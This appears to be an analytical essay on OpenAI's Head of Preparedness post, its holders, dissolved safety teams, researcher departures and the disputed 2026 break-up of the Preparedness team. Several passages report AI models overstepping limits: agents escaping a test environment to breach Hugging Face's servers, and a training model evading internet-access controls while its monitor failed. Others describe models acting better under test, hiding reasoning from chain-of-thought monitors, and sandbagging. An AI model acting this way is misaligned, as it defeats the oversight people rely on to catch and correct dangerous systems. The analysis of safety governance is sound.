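If Singh is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to care about safety, and the two readings of the hire don't really conflict. But commercial demand probably addresses only part of the problem. A bank that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to delete records or leak data, and will notice if it does. It can't easily check whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it gains little from paying for that protection. So customers will push OpenAI much harder towards reliability than towards preventing severe harms, which was Scandinaro's job.

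The two companies were also on bad terms. In the same week, Altman responded angrily to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which made fun of advertising in chatbots. He called them "clearly dishonest", accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, and wrote that "one authoritarian company" could not bring about safe AI by itself. Mowshowitz thought the outburst was a bad sign for whether OpenAI would act responsibly on safety. It at least makes the hire hard to read as a compliment to Anthropic.

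The appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI mainly wanted to take somebody from a rival. The company had been advertising the job since December and needed to fill it regardless of who applied. If OpenAI had wanted to damage Anthropic, a well-known researcher would have been a more obvious target. Few people outside the frontier developers have worked on safeguards for frontier models, so OpenAI was likely to find a candidate at a competitor anyway. Competition can explain where OpenAI looked and how much it had to pay, but not why it wanted a Head of Preparedness.

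Scandinaro also moved in the less common direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. The firm took its retention figures from public, self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and its analysis covered 2023 and 2024.

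The eight-to-one ratio is less precise than it looks. SignalFire's database covers more than 650 million people, but the firm did not publish the number of moves between the two companies, which may have been small, or say whether it had adjusted for their different sizes. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers, and eight went to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, an OpenAI engineer would be only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

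SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among programmers, but did not list safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had also attracted some engineers. That is plausible, particularly for safety researchers, but LinkedIn profiles do not show why people change jobs.

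SignalFire (2026) described "aggressive cross-company talent poaching" at the frontier developers but did not update the ratio. Zeki Data, a British company, has newer figures, also based on public information, from tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki found Anthropic gained 22 such people in 2025 for every one who left, while OpenAI gained 5.7.

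Anthropic's faster growth explains only part of the gap. A fast-growing company will score well on this measure even if it loses people at an ordinary rate, and Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. But if each company had begun 2025 with 100 researchers and engineers and grown at those rates, Anthropic would have gained 152. Since it had a net gain of 21 for each departure, about seven people would have left. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. This is rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years, but it suggests that OpenAI was losing researchers and engineers considerably faster.

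Nolan gives no figure for movement directly between the two companies. Zeki also left out managers and executives, so it might count someone like Scandinaro as leaving Anthropic without counting him as joining OpenAI. His move was a small success for OpenAI, which had mostly been losing to Anthropic in the competition for staff.

### Does the move show which company is safer?

On 15 January, less than three weeks before Altman's announcement, Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, had made the opposite move, from OpenAI to Anthropic. She joined its alignment team, which studies the biggest risks from AI models and how to address them. In three years at OpenAI, she had built its model policy research team, worked on how to deploy GPT-4 and GPT-5, and helped develop rule-based rewards, a method of training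 models to follow explicit rules about safe behaviour.

Over the previous year, Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond when users show early signs of mental distress or come to depend on it emotionally. Mental health was the first problem Altman mentioned when he advertised for a Head of Preparedness. Vallone left OpenAI shortly before it appointed Scandinaro to lead its work on catastrophic risk.

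Vallone works at Anthropic under Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024 and left saying that safety culture and processes there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Bowman, another leader of Anthropic's alignment team, responded to her arrival by writing that he was proud of how seriously the company was taking the question of how an AI system should behave. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) treated her move as part of a pattern in which Anthropic "continues to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI".

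The pattern of departures is more informative than any single case. Leike gave a reason for leaving that bears directly on safety at OpenAI. In the posts that Field quotes, Vallone wrote only that she was eager to continue her research, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East did not specify whether hers was one of the departures linked to disputes over resources. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved on to a start-up by February 2025, so even a move to the company with the better reputation may not last.

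Jacob Coxon compared OpenAI and Anthropic more directly. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic understood the risks well, he thought, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly".

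Coxon's account somewhat supports the case for Scandinaro. If OpenAI's staff took catastrophic risk less seriously than Anthropic's, a leader from Anthropic might help change that. The account also suggests that understanding the risk does not make a company slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon wrote and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

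Anthropic's written promises had also become weaker. In February 2026, the month Scandinaro's move became public, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not make a model safe enough. The decision was among the complaints behind a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's Framework still had its rule on halting development at the Critical threshold, so on this point Scandinaro had joined the company with the stricter written rule.

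A written rule is only one part of a safety record, and companies may pause training without one. By September, as Nolan reported, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The comparison still makes it harder to describe the hire as an expert from a careful company coming to rescue a careless one.

Scandinaro's decision shows that one person who had seen Anthropic from the inside thought the job at OpenAI was worth taking. In the post announcing his move, he gave no reason for leaving Anthropic. He may have believed that OpenAI was becoming safer, or that it was more dangerous than Anthropic and he could do more good there. He may also have been attracted by a more senior job or by the pay, which included equity on top of a large salary.

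## The case against relying on the post

Even an excellent Head of Preparedness might not have been able to do what Altman's announcement promised. The job had been insecure since OpenAI created it, and its holders had only as much influence as the chief executive gave them. Some of the danger may also be beyond the control of anyone OpenAI employs, since even a head with more job security and power could not have made a rival slow down.

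### The earlier heads

Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who first led the Preparedness team, held the job for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, capitalism and geopolitics, reports that the move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns". A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry was at one point the only person at OpenAI in a safety-focused job who had any real power. If that is right, Madry's influence was personal and did not come with the title.

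Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team day to day. Candela gave up the role in late March 2025, after about eight months. The public found out three weeks later, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he was now "an intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He said it had been 11 years since he last contributed code, and he gave no sign of a disagreement over safety. The next day OpenAI published version 2 of the Framework, which a spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing.

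The post then stayed empty for a little over ten months, longer than Candela had held it. OpenAI said other people were doing the work. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. Agarwal was in charge of deciding which mitigations were necessary, and several teams shared testing and safeguards work.

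This answer is partly right, because the Head of Preparedness had no formal place in the chain of decisions, so the chain could work without one. But if OpenAI could manage for ten months without a head, it could do so again whenever a head became inconvenient. The search seems to have begun only in December 2025, which suggests that the company at first meant the new arrangement to last. Altman evidently came to think something was missing, since he then advertised for someone to run the whole programme.

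One problem may have been that nobody could see who was responsible for what. Another former employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This person also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises or who was working on them. That is one anonymous account, but it describes the sort of confusion that a single "directly responsible leader", the job listing's term for the role, should prevent.

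### The teams OpenAI dissolved

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had given less than four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left that month. Leike wrote publicly that building machines smarter than people was "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and that for years OpenAI had put safety behind "shiny products".

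Outsiders can't easily check a charge about culture, but there is one concrete piece of evidence for this one. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and the Obsolete Newsletter cites a Fortune report that the team never received it. Researchers have to experiment on large models to learn how to control them, so without the computing power the team could not do much of what OpenAI had hired it to do.

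OpenAI responded later that month by creating the Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions. Altman was to lead it, and Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, said it had "the same charge" as the team Altman had dismantled. That seems too generous, because a committee that reviews decisions does not replace a team that does research. The committee's membership also changed quickly. By September Altman had left it, and OpenAI had named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, as chair. This probably made the committee more independent. Madry, John Schulman and the safety lead Lilian Weng had also been founding members, but by April 2025 Madry had changed jobs and the other two had left OpenAI.

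OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's executives and board on whether they were prepared for AGI, resigned after six years, mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", adding that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree and that whether the labs would be ready in time was a separate question. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, and its other members moved to various teams. Brundage was arranging to pass some of its projects to the Mission Alignment team, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

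The Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed it "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere, so the team closed within weeks of Scandinaro's appointment, and perhaps before it. Achiam, who led the team, became the company's "chief futurist" and left in July. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so closing it probably did less direct damage to safety research than closing Superalignment.

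OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, merging its safety and research organisations. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving. Scandinaro's post was in Heidecke's department when OpenAI advertised it. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to a vice president of research, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (界面新闻, 2026).

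There is a reasonable case for the merger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment and monitoring had been "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, training models on human feedback made early assistants both better behaved and more useful. People who build a model may also be the first to notice what is wrong with it. But the same executive now has to produce more capable models and find reasons to hold them back. If those duties conflict, there may be nobody of equal rank to argue for safety.

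### Does turnover show that safety was weak?

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts Preparedness as the third safety team OpenAI has dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, though OpenAI disputes that it disbanded Preparedness. A list like this can make ordinary management look sinister. OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, and a company that doubles in size will reorganise fairly often.

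OpenAI's rivals were also losing staff. About a week after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In the same week, two co-founders left xAI and the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

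The losses of 2024 are harder to dismiss. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by late August. For a rough comparison, SignalFire found that OpenAI kept 67% of its recruits for two years. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 14. His count was approximate, and he made it after leaving, while SignalFire measured new recruits across the company. Even so, the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

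Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them. He also said some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

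Some prominent researchers thought in 2024 that the departures did little harm because the work was misguided. Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who considered the AI safety community's fears overhyped. OpenAI can hardly make that argument, since Altman justified Scandinaro's appointment by saying that "extremely powerful models" would arrive soon.

If a company has merely reorganised, the people, resources and duties should all move elsewhere in the company. Mission Alignment mostly fits, because OpenAI reassigned all seven of its staff. Superalignment doesn't, because it lost its leaders and apparently never got its computing power. OpenAI could say who had taken over the Head of Preparedness's duties. The turnover in that post therefore does little to show that the company's tests got worse, but it is good evidence that OpenAI could quietly remove the head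 and leave the job unfilled.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published his reasons for resigning in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Yet he thought the main problem was the company's culture, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough".

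Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the scale of these failures "is growing as systems get more capable". One of his examples was the breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the site's servers.

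He wanted AI companies to copy the safety methods of nuclear plants and busy airports. Chen (2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Redundancy means assuming that any one protection will fail and putting another behind it. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both will fail only once in 10,000, but the second adds almost no protection if the same software fault can disable both.

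In another of Robinson's examples, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access even after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although OpenAI had designed it to. The company was left relying on people to read the alert and react in time. Nuclear engineers would want a separate way to cut the connection, one that still worked after the monitoring system had failed.

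Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his summary: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". A Head of Preparedness could help fix this by recruiting people with that experience, but the recruits would need time and the authority to change how other departments worked. Robinson complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and a head who reports to leadership does not set the launch schedule.

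Robinson also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. He argued that researchers still lack a complete definition of alignment, and that models may be able to recognise a test and behave better during it. The Head of Preparedness could commission research on this but could not make OpenAI wait for the results.

Robinson drew on a warning by Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress in AI created a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson concluded that, if Christiano was right, OpenAI could no longer rely on trial and error, because it might not get a chance to learn from its mistake. Scandinaro had warned of "irrecoverable harm" in February, so he and Robinson may have disagreed less about the danger than about whether OpenAI was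 a good place to work on reducing it.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin noted that, in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This is the best evidence against Robinson's picture of a company that can't slow down, but it doesn't fully answer him, because the failures he described happened while OpenAI was testing or training models, before any launch decision.

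The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers know a good deal about how pumps and valves fail, whereas Pachocki described AI as "grown more than designed" and wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models generalise from their training. Unlike a valve, a capable model might also search for ways around safety barriers, and a trick that defeats one could defeat the others. OpenAI therefore couldn't simply copy the nuclear industry's methods, but this ignorance is hardly a reason to plan less carefully than that industry does.

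Many commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, attacked Robinson's motives instead. Some suspected that he had waited until he was rich to speak out, and others that his warning was marketing for OpenAI's stock-market listing. Wealth may have made it easier for him to speak, but that doesn't make him wrong. OpenAI could also easily rebut at least one of his claims by naming the nuclear or aviation safety experts on its staff.

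### Pachocki's case for shared limits

Pachocki was still OpenAI's chief scientist when he published his essay on 6 September 2026. He expected that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Part of his concern was technical. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trains them on the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. A monitor can then check the reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki called this monitoring the company's main bet for checking whether alignment works, and wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

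He gave several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He hoped that researchers could reverse some of this, perhaps by also monitoring activity inside the network. But if they can't, a Head of Preparedness will have to judge more dangerous models on poorer evidence, and good management can't make up for that.

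Pachocki proposed turning company policies such as the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Any developer that could not show that its next model met the standard would have to stop scaling up. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

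A Head of Preparedness can at most persuade one company to slow down. Suppose OpenAI delays a dangerous model for six months and a rival releases a similar one after two. OpenAI falls four months behind its rival, and the world gains only two months of safety. Every company can make the same calculation, so they may all keep racing even if each would prefer a slower pace. Pachocki described nearly this position. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier, but he did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice.

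A shared standard would remove much of the reason to race. OpenAI would also have less use for the clause that lets it weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Outside enforcers could reject Altman's judgment, a power the Framework gives no employee below him. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company still writes its own.

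The proposal is far from complete because Pachocki did not say where the bar should be or who should set it. Auditors would also face the same problem with monitoring that worries him. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that the world needs powerful, aligned AI to defend it against other AI. He thought there was a "narrow window" in which to use the best models to secure critical computer systems. If the more careful companies alone slowed down, the defenders could fall behind. He answered that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

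OpenAI's plans were less cautious than Pachocki's language. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, pointed out that his essay announced no immediate slowdown. Two days after the essay was published, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki did write that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but this leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed, which is the arrangement he wanted to replace.

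### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time Robinson resigned. The three say OpenAI removed them for putting safety first. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between their dismissals and his departure.

OpenAI first said that the researchers had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. On 8 October the researchers posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation" had confirmed the violations, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

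Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

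Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can share information for a good reason and still break a legitimate rule. Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal to whether such a drastic step was justified. OpenAI's statements did not describe the information, so outsiders can't settle the question.

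The dispute matters for Pachocki's proposal because outside auditors depend on employees who are willing to share information with them. The researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to allow in third-party safety monitors. Even if OpenAI was right about the violations, staff who work with auditors need to know exactly what they may share, and the company's public explanation gave them little guidance. The Head of Preparedness had no more job security than they did, because the job listing allowed OpenAI to dismiss him at any time.

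## Was the Preparedness team disbanded in July 2026?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team at the end of July, just under six months after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment. OpenAI denied this, but it doesn't seem to dispute that Scandinaro had stopped running the team or that specialists in different subjects now divided its work. The disagreement is over whether those specialists still make up a team.

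### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times most likely published its story over the weekend of 15 and 16 August. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), went up at 7:03 a.m. Beijing time on 17 August, which was 12:03 a.m. in London, so the newspaper must have published by the evening of the 16th. It probably hadn't published by 14 August, when Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed recent departures from OpenAI's safety teams without mentioning that any had been disbanded.

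The Next Web, citing the newspaper, reported that OpenAI had put senior staff in existing teams in charge of separate subjects, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cybersecurity. Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement. The original text of Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) refers to "staff cuts", but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

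The story looked worse because OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face breach and was preparing to list its shares. The company described the change as streamlining, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The Next Web hinted that safety had become one of the side quests. There's no evidence that Altman meant this, and journalists gave Sora, a video-making app that OpenAI had closed, as the example.

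Other outlets quickly repeated the report. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, wrote on 17 August that OpenAI would be left without a group devoted solely to anticipating catastrophes. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the break-up as a "hazard" because it could plausibly make future incidents more likely. All of this coverage came from the same newspaper story, so none of it independently confirmed the report.

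### OpenAI's denial

An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget and The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Those are the three Tracked Categories in the Preparedness Framework, the risks for which it sets High and Critical thresholds. The spokesperson did not name the leaders.

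Engadget apologised for publishing inaccurate information. It wrote that it "understands" Scandinaro was no longer Head of Preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. The Next Web put the denial above its original article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget's correction adds little evidence beyond the denial, since Engadget presumably relied on what OpenAI told it.

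The Next Web considered the division of work undisputed, which is nearly right. The Financial Times and OpenAI both described senior people in charge of separate subjects, but the Financial Times put them inside existing teams, while OpenAI stressed that they all report to Jain. Both could be true, since a biosecurity specialist might work with other biosecurity researchers in a group within Jain's department.

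The answer depends on what counts as the team. If it means the people who do preparedness work, OpenAI is right as far as outsiders can tell, because nobody has shown that they left or stopped. But the public evidence favours the Financial Times if a team has to be one group with its own priorities and a leader who has no other job. In its denial, OpenAI named the person in charge of safety as a whole rather than a leader dedicated to preparedness. It also didn't say how many people were still on the team, which could have strengthened its case.

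### Scandinaro's new work and the empty title

Scandinaro spent less time in the post than either Aleksander Madry or Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz had compared the job to teaching Defense Against the Dark Arts, a post in the Harry Potter books that no teacher keeps for more than a year.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor Engadget's note explains why he moved or who decided it. His new job is narrower, but it may not be a demotion. Altman had mentioned the safety of self-improving systems when he advertised the Head of Preparedness post, and a few weeks after the move Jakub Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement. The Framework also requires OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches the Critical threshold in that category. Measuring how close a model is to that threshold could be a more important job than supervising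 all three categories from a distance.

The spokesperson mentioned a research leader for AI self-improvement but did not say that it was Scandinaro. If it was, he went from leading the whole programme to leading about a third of it. If it wasn't, his work on the "implications" of self-improvement may be closer to forecasting, with no formal part in the tests.

Nobody is publicly known to hold the title of Head of Preparedness now. OpenAI did not announce a successor in August, and news coverage from September to early December 2026 appears to mention neither an appointment nor what Scandinaro has done since. The company may have filled the post without announcing it, as it did not announce Madry's move or Candela's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, listed the Head of Preparedness among the officials who may propose updates to it. If the post is vacant, the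 other officials can still propose updates, but the company lacks the person whose main job was to notice when one was needed.

### The changes above the team

A larger reorganisation had begun about three weeks before the reported break-up. On 10 July, WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, had told staff he was leaving. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the department from Lilian Weng in 2024. According to Stan, his work included the preparedness evaluations, so he had some direct involvement in the Preparedness team's work. A newsletter essay, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, says he left at the end of July, which is also when the Financial Times says OpenAI dissolved the team.

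Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. By 18 August the spokesperson was calling her the head of safety, without the word "interim", though it isn't clear whether OpenAI had ended its search. She reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, whose job had previously covered only research and alignment. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

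That puts the specialist responsible for biological risk three levels below Chen, and an objection has to pass through Jain and Glaese to reach him. It also makes the dispute about the team less important, because the specialists work under the executive responsible for producing more capable models whether they form one team or three. The newsletter essay made a similar argument in July, that the number of safety leaders who had left mattered less than the structure they left behind.

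However, the merger may have changed less than it seemed to. Stan counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If so, Scandinaro probably never worked in a department independent of research. But he had been the only person below the head of Safety Systems responsible for the entire preparedness programme, and OpenAI has not said that anyone replaced him.

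Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in July. Her departure got less attention but may have mattered as much. In April 2025, when she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson told Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Axios described her only as someone who had previously led safety teams, so she may have given up the chair before she left. If she still held it, OpenAI lost the head of its safety department and the chair of its main review body in the same month that it moved its Head of Preparedness to other work. These three were among the people best placed to see all of the company's work on severe risks.

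### The case for building safety into development

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, defended the restructuring. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that advances in the technology required "more robust" safeguards. He said the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

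Chen had given a more concrete reason in July. He wrote in the memo Zeff saw that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which had left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

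The problem he described is real. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as Obsolete noted. A separate team that receives a finished model a few days before launch can do little except approve it or ask for a delay. Suppose a new set of training exercises makes a model much better at breaking into networks. A cybersecurity specialist working alongside the people training it might notice in the second week and start building monitoring for hacking attempts while training continues. A separate team might discover the same ability two months later, when the launch date is already set.

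Specialists who know which tools a model can use and where its training data came from may also design better tests for it, because they have a better idea of where to look for trouble. The Next Web added that a central risk team can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on. It said that many security organisations had moved this kind of work into their engineering teams and called the result an improvement. It gave no examples, though, and organisations tend to judge their own restructurings favourably.

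Brockman's argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial. If the Preparedness team only lost its leader, that can't have done much to integrate safety with model development. He was probably defending the July merger as a whole. In that case, he gave a reason for putting Jain's department under Glaese, but not for leaving the Preparedness team without a full-time leader. A Head of Preparedness could have achieved integration by placing specialists in every research group, and still coordinated their work.

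### What a separate team can do

The Next Web's main objection was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This matters most for dangers that don't fit into one subject. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned leaders for the three Tracked Categories but nobody for the Research Categories, which include sandbagging and undermining safeguards. If the cybersecurity testers catch a model hiding its abilities, the biology results for that model are also suspect, even if the biology testers saw nothing odd. Someone has to tell the biology testers and insist that they repeat their tests, possibly a week before a launch that several departments want.

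Jain has the authority to do that, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems. A Head of Preparedness could have worked on this problem full time.

The Next Web's objection is too strong because the Safety Advisory Group should also catch some of these cases. OpenAI had put all safety governance under the group by April 2025, so for more than a year the Preparedness team had not been solely responsible for the overall view of risk. The Next Web was also wrong that a named team had "owned" the decision about whether a model was at the Critical threshold. Under the Framework, the advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and leadership can overrule it. But the group works from reports that other people write. If three specialists each send a sound report on their own subject and none covers what the results mean together, the group has to work that out itself.

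The other traditional reason for a separate team is independence. A biosecurity specialist whose manager needs the model to ship has an incentive to describe an ambiguous result as reassuring. OpenAI's account partly addresses this concern, since the specialists report to the head of safety. They apparently don't report to product managers, although The Next Web's original article had implied that they did. They may still depend on product and research teams for computing time, access to models and promotion, which is much the same weakness the old Preparedness team had.

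So losing a separate team probably hurt coordination at OpenAI more than independence. David Robinson's call for layers of redundancy would support having both arrangements, with specialists inside the research groups to catch problems early and a small central team to check for what they missed. OpenAI could afford both, since CTech put its annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August.

The best evidence that the new arrangement could work came within days. In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so somebody could still raise an alarm and get a response. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The Preparedness team may also have run some of the tests behind it before the reorganisation, in which case the old structure would deserve credit for the slowdown. One decision so soon after the change is not enough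 to tell which structure was responsible.

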